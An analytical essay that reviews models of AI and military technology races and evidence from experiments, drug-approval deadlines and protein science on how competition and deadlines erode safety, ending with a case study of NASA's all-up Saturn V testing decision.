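Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and luck matters less as the race becomes more "decisive". States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. In the high-enmity case they simulated, public knowledge was more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness was above about 6 on their scale, and safer below that.

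Emery-Xu and colleagues' best historical case is the "missile gap". In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had 4, while the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. A false belief about a rival clearly fed a build-up, and the rival's boasting may have helped to create that belief. But the Air Force had its own reasons for a high estimate, and Emery-Xu and colleagues document a growing number of missiles without identifying a safety test that anyone skipped because of the boast.

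They also warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may raise risk needlessly, since people who believe it will think a small advantage decides everything. Their example, excitement over large language models (the technology behind chatbots), has not held up well. They cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, but by 2026, as Rendall and colleagues report, many expected it within a decade. Talk that raises the believed k is sometimes accurate, and in those cases the resulting hurry is a response to the facts.

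### When safer technology leads to more accidents

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) replaced the single choice with a race over many periods. Two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy a modest version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster reduces both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race reduces a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

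In this race, a safety breakthrough can make a disaster more likely. In one example, e is 0.3 and deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%. The safest equilibrium is for both states to hold back while one is ahead, and to deploy only the modest version if they draw level. If engineers reduce that risk to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Each attempt is safer, but the states make so many more attempts that the overall risk rises. Economists call this risk compensation. Further improvements do reduce the danger once both states are already deploying their most powerful versions at every stage, which is more common between bitter enemies.

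Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. When e is high, a state that is behind but still has a fair chance of winning by gambling deploys a technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, which is safer still. Saying "we are falling behind" may therefore be more dangerous than saying "we are level". *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among players in a laboratory.

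### More firms, and firms that race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies rather than states. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the chance of doom if the firm succeeds. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and doom becomes more likely.

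Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A chief executive who says that AI could kill everyone and then builds it anyway may therefore be sincere. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but on one side of the same cutoff it also makes AGI safer, which the researchers say is more likely when there are few firms.

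They add that a firm can gain by committing to go slowly. In the two-developer model with k = 2 and e = 1, if one developer publicly binds itself to a safety of 0.75, its rival chooses 0.625. The first developer's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.28, even though its chance of winning falls to 37.5%. The rival has to believe the promise, so a speech alone wouldn't be enough.

### Changing the assumptions

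In the two-developer model, a disaster hurts the loser as much as the winner. If a rival's disaster left the loser no worse off than the rival's success would have, both developers would choose a safety of 0.75 instead of 0.5 at k = 4 and e = 0.5. Losing to a reckless rival is less bad when the rival bears the damage, so developers have less reason to hurry. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a race of this kind, in which the danger falls only on developers who ignore precautions. Stafford and colleagues also modeled private risks. Their two surprising results still held, but states no longer had a reason to deploy early just to stop a reckless rival from deploying first.

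In the two-developer model, a large enough shared disaster restrains both developers, because a large D lowers the effective e. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that when players choose when to deploy and the first to do so gains a large advantage, they race however large the disaster is. Warnings of catastrophe might therefore restrain developers in one kind of race but not in another.

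The assumption that developers choose only once probably matters most, because real firms can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, with danger growing as the technology gets further ahead of a steadily advancing level of safety. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium of the kind the paper studies is for both firms to race. If it is high, the only one is for both to hold back, even without a regulator. In between, both are equilibria, so each firm will race if it expects the other to race and hold back if it expects the other to hold back. In this middle range, a speech could move firms from restraint to racing by changing what each expects of the other, without changing anyone's view of the prize or of how decisive speed is. The simple formula doesn't include this effect.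 Restraint is also harder to maintain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can stop but can't restart, each suspecting that its rival may be a type that never stops. Even when both firms would rather stop together, every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low. Race talk often describes a rival as an opponent who will never slow down, which can undermine this trust. Faster monitoring can at first make matters worse, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. When monitoring is faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

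If a regulator required both developers to choose safety of at least 0.8, each one's expected payoff at k = 2 and e = 1 would rise from 0.25 to 0.4, so both should want the rule. Bueno de Mesquita offers this as a reason why AI companies might sincerely ask for regulation. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety when their competitors are nearly as careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers a contract in which developers agree beforehand to share their winnings. In the two-developer model, if the winner hands the loser a fifth of the prize, e falls from 1 to 0.75, and safety at k = 2 rises from 0.5 to about 0.67.

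Finally, the formula assumes that any increase in safety slows development, which is often but not always true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But some precautions take no extra time, such as tests run in parallel, and others save time, because an accident can stop a program for months. For these precautions, k is zero or negative, and the developers would choose full safety whatever they thought of their rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues accordingly advise policymakers to be realistic about how much they would gain by cutting safety. An engineer who wants to keep a test could therefore accept everything the leaders say about the rival and still argue that skipping the test wouldn't make the program faster.

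## What experiments and large samples show

The players in the models calculate perfectly and care only about their payoffs. Real people may misjudge what a shortcut gains them, or care too much about losing. Researchers have therefore put volunteers into races and varied what they told people about a rival. They have also compared thousands of decisions by scientists and officials who faced more or less competition, or were closer to or further from a deadline.

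### A race between strangers online

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han describe a race they built much like the ones in the models. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paired them as rival companies in a "technological race". In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps.

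Choosing Unsafe also earned a company more in each round. If both companies chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. Every race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

The company with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied split the prize. A company that won or tied then risked a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race:

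chance of a setback = maximum risk × (Unsafe choices ÷ all rounds)

The loser faced no setback. The groups' instructions differed only in the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. In a race of average length, the two simplest plans would have earned each player the following amounts.

| Maximum risk | Expected units if both always choose Safe | Expected units if both always choose Unsafe | How often players chose Unsafe (round 2 onward) |
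|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict their choices. Instead, players chose Unsafe equally often at both levels, and the gamble each person picked in an earlier task did not predict how they raced. With 241 people in those two groups, the experiment could still have missed a real difference of about six percentage points.

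The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Players in that group chose Unsafe more often, although one figure caption mistakenly reverses the difference. The gap is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages but not in the regression that accounts for partners influencing each other. At 10%, choosing Unsafe was hardly reckless, since two companies that always did so would both come out slightly ahead.

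Even at the 90% risk level, a player facing an opponent who always chose Safe could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds, with only a 10% risk of a setback. That plan would have earned 99 units on average, compared with 59 for a tie. The incentive to edge ahead was therefore strong at every level of risk, which may be why the level mattered so little.

Fernández Domingos and Han did not preregister the analyses that produced the findings in the paper's title. These analyses covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people from the second round onward. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe as when the opponent had just chosen Safe. Someone who would choose Unsafe half the time after an opponent's Safe choice would therefore choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one.

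In the preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger figure probably partly reflects pairs in which both people simply liked playing Unsafe. Players' moves also depended on the whole history of their race, so even the smaller figure may not measure the effect of one Unsafe move on the next.

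The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result barely reaches significance, and only when the model includes the player's first move. In a simpler model, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, unsurprisingly, since choosing Unsafe was how they got ahead.

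Every participant read the same instructions about a race for "technological supremacy", so the experiment can't show whether that wording affected their choices. It also had no group without an opponent. To test the wording, a second set of pairs would need to play the same game with instructions that never mention a race. If those pairs chose Unsafe just as often, the prize for being first would be enough to explain the behavior.

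### Changing only the words

Psychologists and economists have run experiments that change only the wording of a task, though usually in games about cooperation. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma for money, telling some pairs it was the "Wall Street Game" and others it was the "Community Game". The rules and payoffs were identical, but students cooperated roughly twice as often in the "Community Game". Dormitory advisers' predictions of which students were most likely to cooperate were of almost no use.

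A label could change what people want, for example by making greed seem acceptable, or what they expect the other player to do, since a person who expects to be cheated may cheat first. Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2012) tried to separate these two effects in *Social Framing Effects*, using the names "Community Game" and "Stock Market Game". The names made a difference when both players chose at once, but not when only one player controlled their own move or when the second player saw the first one's move before choosing. The researchers concluded that labels mainly change beliefs about others, because an effect on what people wanted should have survived in both of those cases.

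If race talk works the same way, it would matter most when developers can't see what their rivals are doing and each will hold back only if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where both racing and restraint are stable, is one such situation. This is an extrapolation, though, because the students in these games were deciding whether to share money, and their choices put nobody in danger.

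*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes an experiment that tested messages about an actual race. The experiment was part of a 2018 survey of about 2,000 American adults. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more, while others read one of three short news articles. One article quoted a national security official who wanted the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

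Respondents then rated two statements, one in favor of more spending on military AI and the other in favor of cooperation with China even if that reduced America's advantages. They weakly agreed with both, and the two answers were almost unrelated. The nationalist article had little effect. The article with Musk's warning reduced agreement with military spending by 27%, but the one with Hawking's didn't, although both described the same danger. With three articles and two statements there were six chances to find an effect, so finding one is modest evidence that warnings change opinions.

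The nationalist article may have failed because its readers and the comparison group had both already read that a race was under way. GovAI tested the effect of adding an argument to race framing, and no group read a neutral description of the same investments. The survey also measured opinions about policies such as military spending, not decisions about how long engineers should test a technology.

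### Scientists who fear a rival

The best evidence on how competition affects the care scientists take comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit these shapes along with the dates of their work. Each entry includes standard measures of how sharp the data are and how well the proposed shape fits them, so researchers can compare the quality of thousands of projects without relying on anyone's opinion.

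Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would have looked to scientists at the start by predicting its citations from facts already known, such as how many papers had discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were 60% more likely than those at the 10th to have two teams working on them at the same time. Scientists also finished them more than two months faster, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

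Important proteins might simply be harder to work out, so Hill and Stein used structural genomics groups as a comparison. These groups receive government money to fill gaps in the archive and publish papers on only about a fifth of their proteins, so they have less to lose when someone else is first. If important proteins are harder, these groups should struggle with them too.

For every ten-point rise in a protein's importance ranking, quality fell by about 0.08 standard deviations among the structural genomics groups and about 0.20 among everyone else. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition. Across the whole range from unimportant to important proteins, the difference amounts to 0.4 standard deviations of quality and more than four months of working time.

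The comparison is imperfect because structural genomics groups have larger teams and choose simpler proteins, although controlling for size and complexity hardly changed the result. These groups may also care a little about being first, in which case the method understates the effect of competition. Hill and Stein also looked at human proteins, which attract more races because they matter for medicine and are, if anything, slightly simpler than others. Their structures were also finished sooner and were of lower quality.

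The harm from these lower-quality structures is mostly financial, because other teams usually produced better versions later. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Patients could also be harmed, because designing a drug requires a detailed structure of its target. By one common standard, about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures were not detailed enough for that purpose.

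Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Half read that they were fairly confident nobody else was working on anything similar, and half that they were fairly confident another team was. Those without a rival expected to finish in 17 months, and those with one in 11. The group with a rival also planned fewer checks before submitting the paper, but the drop was only 3.4% on an index of six precautions, and between 5% and 10% for the two that matter most, repeating key experiments and running additional ones.

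The scientists planned to cut their time by a third but their checks by only a few percent, perhaps because they meant to work longer hours or put other projects aside. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true drop in care could be larger. Even so, anyone who inferred the loss of care from the shorter schedule would have greatly overestimated it. When 8,237 researchers in ten fields answered the same question, they planned to finish sooner in every field and to run fewer checks in nearly every field.

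This experiment closely matches the models because it changed only what people believed about a rival. But it did so by giving them a fact about another team, without talk of a race or a leader urging them on. Rhetoric would have to make scientists believe the same thing to have the same effect.

Some evidence suggests that scientists already overestimate the harm of losing a race. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners. According to iSchools, the 877 structural biologists they surveyed overestimated both the chance of losing and the penalty for it (e in the two-developer model). Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists think the consequences are "catastrophic when they're probably not". Fear may therefore explain some of their hurry, and telling them the true penalty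 might slow them down, though the survey didn't test that.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), volunteers gathered information and then guessed an answer, either alone or against an opponent. Those with an opponent guessed sooner, on less information, and were wrong more often. Because the researchers assigned the opponents, differences between people who choose to compete and people who don't can't explain the result. However, the game was short and a wrong guess had only minor consequences.

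### Old rivals

Two teams with a long rivalry may care about beating each other for its own sake, and Cold War language is meant to evoke this feeling. To, Kilduff, Ordóñez and colleagues (2018) studied it in *Going for It on Fourth Down*. They found that American professional football teams took more risks against rivals than against other opponents. For example, on their last attempt to gain ten yards, teams facing a rival were more likely to gamble on keeping the ball instead of safely kicking it away. In a second study, people who met a rival face to face in a laboratory also took more risks than people who met someone else.

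Games between rivals differ in other ways, though. Rivals often play in the same division, so a win can count for more in the standings, and coaches who meet every year know each other's weaknesses. The laboratory study rules out those explanations, but it tested volunteers rather than coaches. Gambling on fourth down is program risk, since the worst result is usually a lost game, so it is weak evidence of whether a coach would send an injured player back onto the field.

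### Drugs and the calendar

Researchers can study the effect of deadlines where there is no rival to beat by looking at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug in the United States. In 1992 Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review deadlines. Reviewers had six months for drugs that offered a major improvement and twelve months, later cut to ten, for most others. If the agency missed too many deadlines, it could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff.

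The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 drugs the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. For drugs with a six-month deadline, the monthly chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it dropped steeply after the deadline. There was no such peak before 1992.

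They then followed 337 drugs from the deadline years to see which had problems after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious label, were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so a handful of drugs could change that second figure a lot.

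In an earlier version of this finding, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the rest, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged them, said the agency's own records also contained errors, and published new numbers. The corrected rate for drugs near a deadline was 15%, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In two later analyses, Nardinelli and colleagues and Schick and colleagues still questioned whether the link was robust.

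The main doubt is whether riskier drugs are more likely to end up near the deadline anyway. Reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, but they may take until the last week on a drug with worrying results, which would then cause more problems later even if nobody had hurried. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status and the company's experience, but they couldn't control for the reviewers' private doubts, which would delay a borderline drug.

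Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals around dates that were not official deadlines. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. American reviewers had no official reason to hurry in December, because the FDA counts its output by a fiscal year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think regulators like to finish pending work before the new year.

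Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of harmful side effects in both the United States and Europe. The gap was larger in years when a greater share of approvals came in December, which fits the idea that a heavier workload makes reviews worse. December drugs were no more novel than others, and the gap remained after controlling for the disease and, in the American data, for how widely people used the drug.

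Cohen and colleagues also checked whether companies had timed their riskiest applications to fall due in December, and found no sign of it. American drugs whose application dates made them due in December had no more side effects than others. That result also counts somewhat against their own explanation, because if the December rush made reviews careless, drugs due then should have had at least slightly more side effects. But reviews often finish early or late, so due dates may not predict approval dates well enough to settle the matter.

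The possible harm is large. Cohen and colleagues start with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 side-effect reports for a typical drug. A 20% increase would add about 18,500 reports a year, and about 7.6% of those, or 1,400, would be deaths. Under other assumptions, the estimate rises to 9,000 deaths. A report doesn't prove that the drug caused the death, and the calculation leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. But if even part of the effect is real, a date can make people less careful even without a rival, a speech or a penalty for missing it.

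### Very ambitious targets

Management researchers call a target that looks almost out of reach, like that of a moonshot, a "stretch goal". In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (2017), Gary, Yang, Yetton and colleagues had people run a simulated company, giving some a moderate target and others a stretch goal. The stretch goal didn't improve the average result. A few people did very well, many switched to an easier goal, and some ended up just trying to avoid bankruptcy. People with stretch goals were also more willing to take risks, because they were so far from their target.

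Larrick, Heath and Wu (2009) found in *Goal-Induced Risk Taking in Negotiation and Decision Making* that people given a specific, difficult target took more risks than people told to do their best. A safe option that falls short of the target starts to feel like a loss, which makes a gamble that might reach the target more attractive.

Both studies used random assignment, so we can attribute the changes in behavior to the targets. But participants risked only simulated companies and small sums, with no crew to protect and no safety rule that conflicted with the target. An inspiring speech about a goal may also have less effect than a numerical target that a manager uses to judge performance.

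### The results sorted by what differed

The table groups the studies by what the researchers changed or compared. The three studies of wording measured cooperation or political opinion, not safety checks. The studies that come closest to measuring care all concern competition or dates.

| What differed | Study | Random assignment | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Liberman, Samuels and Ross | Yes | Far more cooperation in the "Community Game" | Outcome is sharing money |
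| Words | Ellingsen and colleagues | Yes | Label worked through beliefs about the other player | Outcome is sharing money |
| Words | GovAI | Yes | One of three messages reduced support for military AI | Everyone had read that a race was beginning |
| Competition | Fernández Domingos and Han | No | Odds of Unsafe play 1.3 to 1.8 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move | No group without a race |
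| Competition | Hill and Stein, archive | No | Quality 0.4 standard deviations lower | Comparison groups differ in other ways |
| Competition | Hill and Stein, survey | Yes | 11 months of planned work instead of 17, and 3.4% fewer checks | Imaginary project |
| Competition | Tiokhin and Derex | Yes | Faster guesses with more errors | Very low stakes |
| Competition | To and colleagues | Only in the laboratory study | More gambles against rivals | Risk of losing a game, not of injury |
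| Deadline | Carpenter and colleagues | No | Odds of a severe warning 3.3 times as high | Difficult drugs may take longer |
| Deadline | Cohen and colleagues | No | About 20% more side-effect reports for December drugs | Drugs due in December showed no increase |
| Target | Gary and colleagues | Yes | More willingness to take risks, no better average result | Simulated company |
| Target | Larrick, Heath and Wu | Yes | More risk-taking with a difficult target | Small sums |

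## The deadline: Apollo's flight tests

The drug studies compared hundreds of approvals at once, so they can show the effect of a deadline but not how it affected any one decision. Many of the Apollo managers' papers survive, so it is possible to trace one deadline, the end of 1969, from Kennedy's speech to a test plan. By the end of October 1963, NASA had decided to fly its Moon rocket with every stage live on the first launch, and to be ready to put astronauts on it after only two successful flights.

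### The deadline and the working target

In a memorandum of April 28, 1961, reprinted in NASA's *Exploring the Unknown*, Vice President Johnson named a Moon landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union. Four weeks later, Kennedy set the deadline as "before this decade is out," which gave NASA at least two more years than Johnson's dates.

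Even so, the date alarmed some of the people who would have to meet it. According to a history published by NASA, one member of the Space Task Group, the team then running human spaceflight, wanted a lunar landing done in an orderly way and thought the plan in the speech was "too much, too fast". The country's only crewed flight, three weeks before the speech, had lasted fifteen minutes.

NASA's managers aimed to land on the Moon in late 1967, which left about two years in reserve before the public deadline of 1969. James Webb, the agency's administrator, explained why in an October 1962 letter to Kennedy, which NASA has published. He wrote that target dates set so far ahead had no better than even odds of being met, but that the odds of landing within the decade were excellent. NASA picked a date that was difficult but not impossible and scheduled the work against it to "insure a driving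 effort", so schedule pressure was partly a management tool.

Kennedy had asked whether NASA could land in 1966 instead. Webb, the NASA administrator, told him that would take a high-risk crash program. Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight, wanted an extra $400 million for Apollo that year, and Webb refused to ask for it. In a taped meeting on November 21, 1962, transcribed by NASA, Kennedy told Webb that the program was "in a sense a race" and that finishing six months behind because it lacked priority would be very serious. The budget director had already sided with Webb, and the target stayed at late 1967 despite Kennedy's direct appeal to the race.

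Hurrying could even have allowed more testing. In January 1963 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, reported that about $100 million more could bring forward the first launch of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, by about five months. He explained in his memorandum, which is in a later volume of NASA's *Exploring the Unknown*, that the earlier launch would give engineers time to test the rocket more and fix its faults before a crew flew on it.

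In April 1963 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research in the Second World War, urged Webb to have the president remove all dates from the plans until experiments had made the situation much clearer. He doubted that there was a race to the Moon, and he expected astronauts to die sooner or later while millions watched. But he objected mainly to the cost, and he didn't claim that the deadline had yet made anyone careless.

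### The review of September 1963

George Mueller replaced Holmes on September 1, 1963. He doubted that the existing schedule would produce a landing by the end of the decade, and he asked two NASA engineers from outside Apollo, John Disher and Del Tischler, to spend two weeks reviewing it. On September 28 they told him that NASA probably could not land within the decade "with acceptable risk". They thought the first attempt would likely come in late 1971, when the program would have cost about $24 billion.

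The late 1971 date assumed that research and development would be capped at $3 billion a year from fiscal 1966, that there would be at most four crewed flights a year, that each mission would take two scheduled flights to accomplish, and that the basic technical approach would not change. They estimated that an extra $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion over three years could have brought the landing forward by one to two years, to between late 1969 and late 1970, and lowered the final bill. Even with that money, the program might have missed the deadline.

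Congress instead gave NASA $0.6 billion less than Kennedy had requested for fiscal 1964, although the agency's budget grew by $1.3 billion. According to NASA's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, Webb told Congress the following spring that a landing within the decade was possible if everything went well, but he would no longer say he was confident of it. With the date fixed and no extra money coming, the technical approach, which Disher and Tischler had held constant, was the obvious thing left to change.

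Mueller had them repeat the briefing to Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager. According to some accounts, Seamans ordered every copy destroyed. One copy survives, with a handwritten note from 1976 in which NASA's historian, Eugene Emme, recorded that Seamans had asked for the copies to be "withdrawn". Withdrawing the copies would have been milder than destroying them, and Emme wrote his note thirteen years after the briefing, but it suggests that a senior official wanted an unwelcome estimate out of circulation.

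### The order to fly everything at once

Rocket engineers had traditionally tested a new launcher one stage at a time. They flew the first stage with dummy stages on top, often filled with water, and added a live second stage only after the first had flown successfully. Mueller wanted "all-up" testing, in which all the rocket's stages are live on the first flight. He announced the idea to the heads of the space centers on October 29, 1963, and told them to avoid "dead-end" tests, meaning tests of hardware that could not fly on a real mission without major changes.

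Two days later Mueller (1963), in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, ordered that the first Saturn V carry live stages and a complete spacecraft. He also told planners to assume that after two successful flights, the third could carry astronauts, although the official schedule would put the first crew on the seventh.

Wernher von Braun, whose team in Huntsville built the rocket, wrote in NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that before Mueller arrived, NASA had expected to need about 20 Saturn Vs. Von Braun thought at least ten would have to fly without a crew before anyone found the courage to launch one with astronauts. The first landing would come perhaps on flight 17, leaving three rockets in reserve. Instead, NASA flew two without a crew. The third took Apollo 8 around the Moon, and the sixth carried Apollo 11 to the first landing.

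The drop from ten to two is a slight simplification. The ten is von Braun's recollection of what he and his colleagues expected, and he misdated Mueller's proposal to 1964. In 1963, Mueller specified six in writing but left himself the option of two, so the number could be reduced later without a new argument about principle.

Von Braun concluded that without all-up testing the first landing could not have come as early as 1969. Mueller's schedule can be used to check this roughly. It spaced the launches two to three months apart, but the first Saturn V flew ten months late, in November 1967. The table starts the same sequence from that month and adds the seven months that passed between the first crewed Saturn V flight and the landing. The last column adds another seven months for delays, because the third Saturn V fell that far behind the planned spacing.

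| Uncrewed Saturn Vs before a crew | First crew at Mueller's pace | Landing at Mueller's pace | Landing with the actual slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | May 1968 | December 1968 | July 1969 (as happened) |
| 6 | February 1969 | September 1969 | April 1970 |
| 10 | October 1969 | May 1970 | December 1970 |

NASA would have missed the deadline with ten uncrewed flights even if nothing else had gone wrong. With six, it could have met the deadline only by launching every two to three months from the start, a pace it didn't reach until after Apollo 8. The calculation is crude, because some of the delays came from faults that more flights might have exposed in a different order, and because it leaves out the extra rockets that stage-by-stage testing would have required.

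### Deadline, missile practice and engineering

The documents leave little doubt that the deadline mattered. When Klesius (2011), in *A&S Interview*, asked Mueller what had given him the confidence to overrule von Braun's people, Mueller first said that there "wasn't any other way" to finish on NASA's schedule. The engineers in Huntsville were incredulous when they heard the plan, but they couldn't produce a compelling argument against it while everyone was under pressure to land by 1969. Some tried to persuade Seamans that it was foolish. He heard them out and told them to talk to Mueller.

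But all-up testing was already in use before Mueller proposed it for Apollo. According to NASA's history of the launch site, the Minuteman missile was the first to use it, and Mueller came from a company that gave the Air Force engineering help on its missiles. The first Minuteman fired from an underground silo blew up in August 1961, but Mueller still thought the method would save Apollo many months and millions of dollars. He probably would have proposed it with a later deadline too. In the 2011 interview, he said he would have argued for an all-up flight in 2009, when NASA launched its new Ares I-X rocket with a dummy upper stage and had no deadline to reach the Moon that year.

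There was also an engineering argument, which von Braun came to accept. Water is much denser than liquid hydrogen, so dummy stages filled with water need smaller tanks. A Saturn V with only its first stage live would therefore have been much shorter than the real one. Air would have flowed around it differently, and it would have bent and vibrated differently, so engineers would have been testing the wrong rocket. They could have built full-size dummy stages and filled them with hydrogen, but then they might as well have fired the stages. Mueller added that stage-by-stage testing requires a new vehicle design for every step, and that it is better to discover a faulty upper stage on the first launch than on the fourth.

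Von Braun's written reply of November 8, 1963, was more guarded than his later praise. He saw no fundamental reason not to fly all-up the first time. His "important reservation" was that NASA should formally recognize clear fallback positions.

Judging by the timing, talk of a race is the weakest of the possible causes. On September 20, 1963, Kennedy proposed to the United Nations that the Americans and Soviets go to the Moon together. On October 26, Khrushchev told visiting journalists that his country had no plans to send people there. Three days later, the day Mueller announced all-up testing, Wiesner sent Kennedy a plan for a joint program. NASA made its boldest cut in flight testing when the White House had seldom been less eager to describe Apollo as a race.

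The race had produced the deadline, and Kennedy assured a worried congressman that the national effort would continue if cooperation failed. By the autumn of 1963, though, the deadline could put pressure on managers even without the rhetoric that had created it. The deadline and the budget best explain why Mueller wanted so few uncrewed flights, and his missile experience and the argument about partial rockets explain why he thought so few would be enough.

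### Apollo 6 and the next Saturn V

The first Saturn V flew on November 9, 1967, as Apollo 4, and met all its objectives. The second, Apollo 6, on April 4, 1968, went badly. NASA's *Race with the Decade* describes four faults, spread over every part of the vehicle:

| Part | Fault | Cause that engineers found | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | Shook lengthwise for about 30 seconds, at up to 0.6 g | Surges in the propellant lines, probably aggravated by two engines tuned to the same frequency | Helium in the oxygen valves, as a shock absorber |
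| Second stage | Two of five engines shut down | A flexible section of the igniter's fuel line, which vibrated and broke in a vacuum | Stronger lines without that section |
| Third stage | Engine failed to restart in orbit | The same fuel-line weakness | The same change |
| Adapter around the lunar module | A panel blew out | Heat and moisture built up pressure inside the panel | A layer of cork and vent holes |

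Engineers call the lengthwise shaking "pogo", after the pogo stick. On the earlier Gemini program, NASA had limited it to 0.25 g with a crew aboard.

Two of these faults support Mueller's engineering argument. Apollo 4 shook by only 0.1 g, probably because it carried a crude weight in place of the lunar module. Apollo 6 carried a test article with the lander's actual shape and mass, and it shook harder. The igniter's fuel line had passed its ground tests because liquid air formed on its outside and damped the vibration, but liquid air could not form in space. If the program had flown the first stage alone several times, it would have found the igniter problem much later.

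NASA now had to decide whether the third Saturn V should carry a crew. Mueller's 1963 order called for two successful flights before a crewed one, and he and Samuel Phillips, the program's director, concluded that Apollo 6 had not been a success overall. Under a strict reading of the order, NASA still needed another uncrewed flight. It kept that option open through the middle of the year by preparing both a dummy spacecraft and a real one for the next rocket.

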